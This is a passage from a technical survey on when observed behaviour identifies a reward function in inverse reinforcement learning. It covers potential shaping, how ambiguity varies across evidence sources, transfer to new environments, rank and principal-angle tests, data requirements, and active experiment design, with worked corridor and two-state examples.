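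A designer can use this to give hints. If square 4 of a corridor has a potential of 0 and square 3 has a potential of 1, a mouse gets 0.9 for stepping from 4 to 3. It loses 1 for stepping back, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. The conflated proxies of Marklund and colleagues are harmful because they add a state's value to its reward without deducting it when the agent leaves.

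If episodes can end, the potential of every final state must be zero, or the shaping terms don't fully cancel. Adding a constant c to the reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. That potential isn't zero in final states, which is why the mouse avoids the cheese.

The last kind of change alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose the floor is icy, and pressing left moves the person 80% of the time and leaves them in place the other 20%. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for slipping averages 0.8. So does a reward of 0 for moving and 4 for slipping. The person has to choose before knowing the result, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution in their work on partial identifiability. It also allows any reward for a step that can't happen, since that step contributes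 nothing to the average.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which of these changes stay hidden from an observer with unlimited data from one environment. Besides behaviour, they considered judgements about trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions. The table covers environments where episodes never end and excludes steps the agent can never take.

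| Evidence | Adding a constant | Rescaling | Potential shaping | Moving reward between next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Soft-optimal policy, β known | Hidden | Revealed | Hidden | Hidden |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden if all starting states have the same potential | Revealed |
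| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Hidden | Revealed | Hidden if all starting states have the same potential | Revealed |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Revealed | Revealed | Hidden if all starting states have zero potential | Revealed |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |

Many more reward changes than the four in the table leave the optimal actions the same. Suppose rewards in the three-square corridor can depend on the button as well as the square, so there are six numbers to find. We can build a reward that fits by choosing any value for each square, then setting the rewards so that pressing left achieves exactly that value and pressing right falls short of it by any amount. The three values and the three shortfalls are all free. A soft-optimal person sometimes presses right, and how often they do so in each square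 reveals the size of the shortfall there. Only the three values then stay free, and changing them is potential shaping.

The first row assumes that the person displays every optimal action. If they display only one of two equally good actions, the learned reward will wrongly treat the other as worse. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward still won't make a bad action look optimal. A person's path also contains less information than their policy. A soft-optimal person eventually visits every state they can reach, but an optimal person may never visit some of them. The rewards in those unvisited states can be almost anything, provided they don't make it worthwhile to go there.

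It may seem odd that noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is that, in this model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose judges compare a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero. If they prefer the step with probability p, its reward is

(1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

With β at 1, a preference of 73% for the step means its reward is 1. Judges who never made mistakes would prefer the step every time, which would reveal only that its reward is positive. Inferring the size of a reward from mistakes depends on getting the noise model exactly right. A judge who ignores the options and picks at random a tenth of the time also makes mistakes, but those mistakes contain no information about the size of a reward.

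Skalse and colleagues arrange the sources in a partial order by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that are indistinguishable under the first are also indistinguishable under the second. Anything an observer can calculate from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself. For example, an observer can turn noisy preferences into noiseless comparisons by taking the majority choice for each pair, so noiseless comparisons can't contain more information than noisy preferences.

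Later uses of the reward can be placed in the same order. Any source in the table is enough to find an optimal policy for the environment the evidence came from, because none of the hidden changes affects which actions are optimal. But noiseless comparisons of fragments aren't always enough. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of m, a gamble gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the episode then ends. Noiseless comparisons may reveal only that m is between 0 and 1, while the right choice depends on whether m is above 0.5. Comparing lotteries over trajectories would reveal whether it is.

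Other uses of a learned reward leave less room for ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues note that training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be safer to have a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify such a reward. Suppose the intended reward in the three-square corridor is 1 on square 1 and 0 elsewhere, and an observer has learned a reward that also gives 0.8 on square 3. Both rewards have the same optimal policy. The following returns are for an agent that starts on square 3.

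| Policy | Return under the learned reward | Return under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Always press right | 8.0 | 0 |
| Press at random | 6.0 | 2.5 |

An agent that switches from pressing at random to always pressing right earns more of the learned reward but no longer earns any of the intended one. Soft-optimal behaviour would have ruled out this learned reward, because reward functions that produce the same soft-optimal behaviour always rank policies in the same order.

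Sources of evidence that hide different changes to the reward can make up for each other. An observer who knew the value of every action in every state could detect potential shaping, but not reward moved between next states. Exact returns of whole trajectories have roughly the opposite limitation. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. However, Skalse and colleagues observe that most sources from the same environment hide similar changes.

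### When the dynamics change

All the tolerance above depends on using the reward in the environment where the evidence came from. In the example of the person who always presses left, let the intended reward be 1 on square 1 and 0 elsewhere. Shaping this reward, with each square's value as its potential, gives a reward of 0 for pressing left on any square. Pressing right gives −0.9 on square 1, −1.71 on square 2 and −0.81 on square 3. The shaped reward has the same optimal policy as the original and leads to exactly the same soft-optimal behaviour.

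If the buttons are swapped so that pressing left moves the agent right, an agent with the new reward still keeps pressing left. If it starts on square 3, it stays there and gets an intended return of 0, the lowest possible, when it could have had 8.1.

The proof that potential shaping is harmless doesn't use the transition probabilities, but it does assume that the added term depends on the square where the agent actually lands. A reward written in that form would still lead the agent to square 1 after the swap. The reward in the example fails because it depends on the button instead and has the old layout built into it. The two rewards differ only on steps that were impossible before the swap, such as pressing left on square 2 and landing on square 3, so no evidence from the original corridor could have distinguished them.

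Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. For any numbers assigned to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward fits the old evidence perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment. This applies to every source of evidence that can't detect reward moving between next states, including optimal and soft-optimal policies.

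The proof needs only two equations per action. On the icy floor, a reward of 8 for moving and −28 for slipping averages 0.8, just as the intended reward does. If the chance of slipping rises from 20% to 50%, the average becomes −10, while the intended reward averages 0.5. Smaller changes in the ice require more extreme rewards to produce the same average. If the chance of slipping rises only to 21%, an average of −10 requires a reward of about 217 for moving and −863 for slipping. An observer who knows roughly how large rewards can be can therefore rule out more of them than the theorem implies, at least for small changes.

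Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out moving reward between next states. But this assumption is a claim about what the person wants, and it is false for someone who hates slipping. It also doesn't prevent the failure with the swapped buttons, because the reward in that example depends only on the square and the button.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far an inferred reward can be trusted in other environments. They assume a soft-optimal person with a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each possible change in the weights, they calculate how much it would alter the person's policy. If it wouldn't alter the policy at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. These undetectable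 changes come from potential shaping and from states that the person can't reach.

A learned reward transfers to a new environment only if the changes to the reward that affect behaviour there overlap enough with those that affected behaviour in the old one. For example, if a wall blocks off part of a maze, the demonstrations contain no information about the rewards behind it, but those rewards matter once someone removes the wall. The error bound of Villin and colleagues includes a part that more demonstrations can't reduce when the new environment is unlike any that the observer can use for demonstrations.

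### What a new environment can settle

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity by whether a change of environment could ever remove it. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call the ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational unidentifiability. It is harmless for someone who acts optimally, because it concerns only the units of the reward, like the choice between dollars and cents.

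Amin and Singh put the constant reward under the same heading, although an observer who settled on it could not predict what the person would do. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward only if the person's true reward isn't constant.

If rewards can depend on the whole step from one state to the next, potential shaping is also representational, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They also proved that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can make the agent's policy suboptimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

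Amin and Singh call all the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and new environments can reduce it. They prove that an observer who is free to build any environment can find a state-based reward to any precision, apart from its units. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent might also value another square, y, because it would pass through y whenever that added no steps. Moving the walls reveals that it does value y, and that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

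The same method can measure the hidden reward on square 3 of the corridor if we insert extra squares that pay nothing between it and square 1, which pays 1 per step. A person who starts on square 3 will stay there if it pays more than 0.9 to the power d − 1, where d is the number of moves to square 1. If they walk to square 1 when it is five moves away but stay when it is six, square 3 must pay between 0.59 and 0.66.

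## When does observed behaviour determine the reward?

An observer can learn more from a soft-optimal agent than from one that always takes the best action. Watching a soft-optimal agent in two environments can be enough to determine its reward, apart from an added constant. With further assumptions, one environment is enough.

### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues model a soft-optimal agent as one that is paid for randomness. At each step it collects the reward f(s, a) plus λ times the entropy of its policy in that state, which is highest when it picks all actions equally often. The weight λ is 1/β, where β is the measure of decisiveness used earlier. Write v(s) for the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, entropy included, and E[v(s′)] for the average value of the next state after action a. The best policy is then

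π(a|s) = exp((f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s))/λ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

An observer who knows the policy, λ, γ and the transition probabilities knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except v. Any reward that explains the behaviour must therefore have this form, with its own value function as v.

The first theorem of Cao and colleagues adds the converse. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the formula gives exactly one reward for which the agent follows π and has those values. To see why, start from the equation that a soft-optimal agent's values must satisfy:

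v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp((f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ)

Substituting the formula for f turns each term of the sum into π(a|s) × exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is v(s), as required. No other values V can satisfy the equation for the same reward. In the state where V exceeds v by the most, the excess is at most γ times the largest excess among the states that follow. So the largest excess is at most γ times itself and can't be positive. The same argument shows that V can't fall short of v anywhere.

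With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, which is the potential shaping already seen in the three-square corridor. One of these only adds a constant to the reward, but the other n − 1 can change what an observer predicts elsewhere.

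### A rival in two states

Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, with two buttons, "stay" and "switch". It gets a reward of 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, whichever button it presses. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5.

The agent can reach the same two states from A as from B, so being in B is worth 1 more than being in A. After discounting, heading for B is worth 0.5 more than heading for A. The odds of heading for B are therefore e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so the agent heads for B with probability 0.622 from either state.

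If v is zero in both states, the formula gives the rival reward log π(a|s), which is −0.47 for heading for B and −0.97 for heading for A. Every state then has the same value, so an agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead. It chooses by the immediate reward alone and ends up with the same probabilities. Cao and colleagues argue that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, implicitly models the person as shortsighted in this way.

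The two agents come apart when the situation changes.

| Situation | Heads for B, true reward | Heads for B, rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| γ = 0.5, effects of the buttons swapped | 0.622 | 0.378 |

More patience makes B more attractive to an agent with the true reward but makes no difference to an agent with the rival reward. When the buttons are swapped, the agent with the true reward changes buttons, while the other keeps pressing the same ones.

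### What a second agent adds

Suppose the observer watches two soft-optimal agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They could be one person before and after a change in circumstances. Each agent gives a formula for f, and subtracting one from the other removes f:

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π̃(a|s) = (ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)]) − (v(s) − γE[v(s′)])

The tilde marks everything belonging to the second agent. The observer knows the left-hand side, so this is a set of n × k linear equations in 2n unknown values. Two solutions can differ only by functions w and w̃ that satisfy

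w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

Suitable constants w and w̃ always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if at least one of w and w̃ is constant in every solution, which forces the other to be constant as well.

Their second theorem follows directly. If the pair is value-distinguishing, the equations fix v up to a constant, and the formula then fixes f up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both agents.

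The condition can be checked by hand for the two discount factors in the example. Let d = w(B) − w(A) and d̃ = w̃(B) − w̃(A). The equations for "stay" are 0.5w(A) = 0.1w̃(A) and 0.5w(B) = 0.1w̃(B), so 0.5d = 0.1d̃. Subtracting the equation for "stay" in A from the one for "switch" in A gives 0.5d = 0.9d̃. These two equations for d and d̃ can both hold only if d and d̃ are zero, which makes w and w̃ constant.

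The observer can now work out the reward. Let L be the logarithm of the odds of heading for B, which is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second. Let D be the value of B minus the value of A. The formula for f gives two facts about the reward:

extra reward for heading for B instead of A = L − γD

extra reward for pressing "stay" in B instead of in A = L + (1 − γ)D

Each left-hand side is the same for both agents. Subtracting the first line from the second gives D, so D is also the same for both. The first line then gives 0.5 − 0.5D = 0.9 − 0.9D, so D is 1. Heading for B therefore earns nothing extra in itself, and being in B earns 1 more than being in A, which is the true reward. The rival reward is ruled out because it requires D to be 0.

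Swapping the buttons also gives a value-distinguishing pair. Cao and colleagues found that a second discount factor is always enough in a one-dimensional version of Kalman's control problem with random noise.

### When one environment is enough

An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state doesn't need the second agent. In the example, heading for B then has no extra reward of its own, so L − γD is zero. With L and γ both equal to 0.5, D is again 1.

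Cao and colleagues work out when this succeeds in general. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. If each action has one certain result, the observer can determine a state-based reward, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. In the corridor of three squares, a person on square 1 can end up on 1 or 2, and a person on square 2 can end up on 1 or 3, so square 1 is linked to both of the others. A soft-optimal person's behaviour there would therefore reveal the reward on square 3, which could have been anything up to 0.9 for the person who always pressed left.

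The chain breaks on a chessboard where the agent must move one square horizontally or vertically every turn. Each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no link joins a white square to a black one. Adding 5 to the reward on every black square doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because all paths from a given square visit black squares at the same times and so gain the same amount. Letting the agent stay still on one square would repair the chain.

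The observer can partly test the assumption that only states matter. In the two-state example, this assumption implies that the agent heads for B equally often from A and from B. If the agent did so 62% of the time from A and 70% from B, no state-based reward would fit. But an agent with the rival reward would pass this test, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the agent likes being in B.

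A deadline can also make one environment enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that know how many steps remain and whose reward stays the same over time. The agents' behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, which gives the observer some of the information that a second discount factor would.

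Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in A and makes two decisions. The last decision can't affect any later reward, so the agent presses each button half the time, and the observer learns that the reward doesn't depend on the button itself. At the first decision, the agent heads for B with probability 0.622. The log odds are 0.5, which must equal γ times the extra reward in B. Since γ is 0.5, the extra reward is 1. An agent with the rival reward would still head for B 62% of the time at the last decision, so the observer can rule that reward out.

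Kim and colleagues consider environments where each action has only one possible result and the agent can get from any state to any other. They prove that, with a long enough deadline, observed behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every round trip. The chessboard is periodic because every round trip takes an even number of moves, so observed behaviour cannot show the bonus of 5 on black squares, however long the deadline.

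Such an environment is aperiodic if it has one place where the agent can stand still. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying put. The mouse would also have to know when the session ends. If it behaved as if the session would never end, its behaviour would again leave the reward with one free number per state.

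Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with random results, under two conditions. The first, full access, requires that an agent starting in the initial state and choosing actions at random has some chance of being in any given state at the last decision. The second, full action-rank, concerns the average discounted time that the agent spends in each state. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of these times, one per state. With n states, n of these lists must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In the two-decision example, staying in A gives (1.5, 0) and moving to B gives (1, 0.5), which are independent.

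If both conditions hold and the observer knows any final reward paid at the deadline, the policy determines the reward up to a constant. The access condition isn't enough without the rank condition. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a state picked at random. The agent can reach every state, but its choice of action doesn't affect where it goes, so it behaves randomly however much it prefers some states to others.

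### A test for several agents

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to verify because it refers to all possible functions w and w̃. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the table of transition probabilities in the first environment as T¹ₐ and in the second as T²ₐ. Place two blocks side by side,

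[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the results for all the actions into one tall matrix. The two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. It can never be 2n, because the added constant always stays hidden. For m agents, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank mn − 1.

If only the discount factors differ, a shorter test is to subtract every other action's transition table from the first action's, stack the differences, and check that the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. A single agent reveals a state-based reward under the same condition, so a second discount factor doesn't help on the chessboard either.

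Environments without special structure seem to meet the rank condition easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 sets of random transition probabilities for 18 states and 5 actions, and every set gave the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two agents whose moves went astray at different rates, and also from two agents with different discount factors.

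In many realistic environments, however, behaviour doesn't determine the reward, because they contain something that no action affects. For example, an agent's reward might include a bonus on sunny days. The agent can't change the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy it could follow from today. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some variable changes independently of the actions and of everything else in the state, observing more agents can never determine the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each agent's environment. Such variables are common in economic models. In a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, with productivity shocks that the firm can't influence, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but identification required 799.

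This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't affect the weather, but it would matter if the agent learned to seed clouds.

Knowing more about the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. In the investment model, the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three quantities from its accounts: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and new investment. When Rolland and colleagues considered only weighted sums of these three, the behaviour of two agents determined the weights exactly. This left no uncertainty even about an added constant, because no combination of the three quantities is constant.

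### Transfer without identification

An observer may not need to identify the reward to predict behaviour in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the first two agents gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing new about the reward. In terms of the matrices, adding the third environment must raise the rank by exactly n.

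Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent is pushed around by a wind it can't control. The reward cannot be identified in this setting, and observing a fifth agent added no information once four had been observed in different wind patterns. The reward recovered from those four was wrong, but it still produced the right policy under a new wind pattern. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of agents needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. In the investment model, observing two firms with mild productivity shocks was enough to predict the behaviour of a third whose shocks were at least 15 times as large.

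### Environments that are nearly the same

Each of these conditions is either met or not, and all of them assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. When observations are limited, a pair of environments can meet a condition and still be useless for identifying the reward.

In the two-state example, the observer calculates D, the value of B minus the value of A, as

D = (L₂ − L₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁)

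where L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of heading for B under the two discount factors. Suppose the observer estimates each from 10,000 choices, pooling those made in A and B. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.02. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, dividing by 0.4 gives D a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to tell the true reward (D = 1) from the rival (D = 0). With 0.5 and 0.51, the observer divides by 0.01 and the standard error is about 2.9. Matching the accuracy of the first pair would take about 1,500 times as many choices.

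Errors in the transition probabilities cause similar trouble. The rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small changes, so a matrix that should fail the test will usually pass once estimation errors have crept in. Rolland and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. A direction that the matrix squashes to zero has a singular value of zero. The constant always accounts for one of these, so the test looks at the second smallest, σ, and requires

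σ > ε × √(2k) × (the larger discount factor)

where ε is the largest possible error in any transition table and k is the number of actions. In the two-state example, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 pass as long as ε is below about 0.18. For 0.5 and 0.51 the limit is about 0.009.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. One of two states gives a reward of 1 per step. In the first environment, the agent lands in the other state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the second, it does so 25% of the time, except that one action in one state raises that chance slightly. The agent has little influence in either environment, so it behaves almost randomly in both, and the reversed reward fits its behaviour almost perfectly.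 The example passes the rank test however small the increase from that one action is. But in a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.8 short of the best possible discounted total of reward and entropy.

The second principal angle can replace the yes-or-no test. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a flat space through the origin, like a line or a plane. The spaces for two environments always share one direction, which is adding a constant to the reward. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between the two spaces once that direction is set aside. If it is zero, some other change leaves behaviour the same in both environments. If it is small, some other change barely affects behaviour in either.

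In the two-state example with γ at 0.5, swapping the buttons gives an angle of 53 degrees. If the buttons instead misfire 1% of the time, so that each occasionally does the other's job, the angle is 0.46 degrees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both agents are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward in any environment is within

ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ/2))

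of optimal for the true one, where θ is the angle and c depends on the problem. Other things being equal, this guarantee is about 12,000 times weaker for the misfiring buttons than for the swapped ones.

The number c can be extremely small. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R and λ at 1 and γ at 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Decisive agents are hard to learn from because they rarely make mistakes. When λ is 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 10 takes the worse one about once in 22,000 times. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their bound covers the worst case and may be far too pessimistic. They tested two agents on a grid, one with wind from the north and the other with wind from the east. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned reward transferred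 better to new conditions.

Although similar environments do little to help identify a reward, a reward learned in one can be reused in another. A second theorem covers a reward learned from a single agent. If the candidate rewards are bounded and the new environment is close to the old one, measured by the largest principal angle, the learned reward is nearly as good as the true one in the new environment. In the two-state example, when the buttons misfire 1% of the time, an agent with the rival reward still presses the button for B with probability 0.622, compared with 0.620 for an agent with the true reward. This is reassuring after the icy-floor example, where the learned rewards could be of any size.

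### How much data it takes

Recent statistical work shows how the error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and study how well an observer can estimate the weights from n demonstrations. Their result depends on curvature, which measures how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to a given change in the weights. Along each direction of change, roughly,

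curvature × (error in that direction)² ≤ constant/n

A change with a hundredth of the curvature therefore takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations to estimate equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this rate when actions have deterministic results and the agent is soft-optimal for one of the candidate rewards.

The new rate is a large improvement on earlier bounds on the learned policy's imitation error, which shrank only with the square root of n. It doesn't solve the problem of nearly identical environments, because the curvature is still small. Villin and colleagues extend the analysis to several environments, whose curvatures add up. A second environment is valuable when it has high curvature in the directions where the first has little, while one that resembles the first mostly adds curvature where it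 was already high.

Their experiments show that the benefit of spreading demonstrations across environments depends on how similar those environments are. They generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and learned a reward from 100 demonstrations. They then trained policies on that reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss. When the ten environments differed to a similar degree, taking demonstrations from each in turn gave a largest loss of 0.03, compared with 0.18 when all 100 came from a single environment. When some of the ten were much more alike than others, the losses were 0.20 and 0.24. Taking turns helped much less in that case because it uses as many demonstrations on near-duplicates as on environments that provide new information.

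## Can environments be chosen to separate the candidates?

Amin and Singh study an experimenter who picks the environments and watches an optimal agent in each, much as a psychologist might rebuild a maze to learn what a mouse values. In their grid example, moving the walls revealed that the agent preferred square y, 4 steps away, to square x, 11 steps away. If the agent then stays on y for good and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the reward at y must be at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the reward at x.

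### An experimenter who can build anything

Suppose each state has its own reward, and the experimenter can set every transition probability and see what the agent would do in every state. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards, then measures the rewards of the others relative to those two.

To find the state with the highest reward, the experimenter puts the states in pairs. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the partner state. An optimal agent settles in whichever of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment compares all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the remaining states, so about log₂ d experiments find the best of d states. A similar process of elimination among the losers finds the worst.

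The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, one button keeps the agent in place and another leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, this gamble is worth p, so the agent stays if the state's reward is above p and gambles if it is below. The experimenter sets each new p at the midpoint of the range in which the reward can still lie, so each choice halves that range.

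In an example with four states, A, B, C and D have rewards of −4, 1, 4 and −6, which become 0.2, 0.7, 1 and 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. Experiment 1 pairs A with B and C with D, and the agent settles in B and C. Experiment 2 pairs B with C, the two states the agent chose, and A with D, the two it didn't. The agent settles in C and A, so C is the best state and D the worst. The gambles then show where A and B fall on the scale.

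| Experiment | p in A | Choice in A | Range for A | p in B | Choice in B | Range for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Gamble | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.125 | Stay | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.625 | Stay | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.1875 | Stay | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.6875 | Stay | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

The midpoints of the last two ranges, 0.22 and 0.72, are within 0.02 of the true values. The experimenter never learns the units, so they can't tell that the rewards run from −6 to 4.

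The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the largest error allowed on the scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and an ε of 0.001, fewer than 30 experiments are enough. But each experiment reveals the agent's choice in all 1,000 states. An experimenter who has to put the agent in one state and watch would see only one choice per trial, because the agent either stays put or gets stuck in the best or worst state. The gambles alone would then take about 9,000 trials.

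### A fixed menu of mazes

Amin and Singh consider this much power unrealistic. For example, an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze can't make a mouse move from the bottom corner to the top in a single step. So they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments and wants to shrink the volume of the feasible set in as few experiments as possible.

Their greedy rule plans one experiment at a time and assumes the least informative result. For each available environment, the experimenter considers every way the agent might behave, given the rewards still possible, and finds the behaviour that would rule out the least. The experimenter then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. Suppose 16 candidate rewards remain. In one maze, 8 of them would lead the agent to turn left and 8 to turn right. In another, the split is 15 to 1. The second maze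 could rule out 15 candidates or only 1, so the experimenter picks the first, which is sure to rule out 8.

Looking only one step ahead could in principle miss a good combination of experiments. Submodularity, or diminishing gains, limits the loss. An experiment with a given result rules out the same rewards whenever it is run, but running it later may add less because earlier experiments may have already ruled out some of those rewards.

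Suppose n planned experiments are guaranteed to rule out a volume V, and a greedy experimenter is still short of V. Together, those n experiments would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/n of it alone. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each greedy experiment therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/n of the gap, and after n × ln(V/ε) experiments the gap is at most ε. If five planned experiments could rule out V, about 23 greedy ones would rule out 99% of it.

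A feasible set with a small volume can still be long and thin, with two very different rewards at its ends, so a small volume doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Amin and Singh therefore measured accuracy directly, on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They took the largest error in the estimated reward on any square and averaged it over 20 simulations.

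| Choice of mazes | Rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of two ways of drawing random mazes | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

An estimate that found the reward of 10 and put 0 everywhere else would have an error of 1, so the estimate from 25 random mazes was barely better. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, while the greedy one had not. The greedy method gained its advantage by choosing among only 10 mazes each round. Amin and Singh drew these at random because computing the greedy rule exactly was impractical, and picked the best using 1,000 reward functions sampled from the feasible set.

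### Learning from corrections

An assistant that works for someone usually can't choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an agent that proposes a policy for each task in a sequence. The person's reward is the sum of a task reward, which the agent knows, and a personal part, which is unknown to the agent and the same in every task. For a self-driving car, the task reward might cover parallel parking, and the personal part might cover courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the proposed policy falls more than ε short of the best one, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. Otherwise the person only has to approve the policy.

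Suppose the personal part consists of d unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the candidates and acts as if its centre were the truth. When the agent makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the agent's under the true reward, but no better under the centre. The task reward is the same in both comparisons, so it cancels. The true reward therefore lies on one side of a flat cut through the centre, and the agent discards the other half. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half.

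Each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because no cut removes a candidate within ε/2 of the truth. Amin and colleagues conclude that

mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

For 10 unknown numbers and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. Any algorithm can also be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows as d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of unknown numbers. In the proof, an adversary asks about each unknown number in turn and sets the task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. Each round of d questions causes d/2 mistakes on average and halves the range of possible values for each number. For the same d and ε, that comes to about 17 mistakes, far fewer than 1,065.

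Later work on a nearly identical problem closes most of this gap. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a navigation service that recommends a route and then receives data on which route the driver takes. Its method cuts through the centre of gravity instead of the centre of an ellipsoid. Any flat cut through the centre of gravity leaves two pieces of comparable volume, however many unknown numbers there are. With 10 unknowns, the ellipsoid method guarantees a reduction of only about 4% per mistake. The paper proves that the total loss over T rounds is at most of order d × log T. As *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains, every round that has a loss of at least 1/T shrinks a slightly enlarged candidate region by a constant factor. With ε in place of 1/T, the same argument limits the number of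 mistakes to order d × log(1/ε), if the candidates lie in a ball of radius 1.

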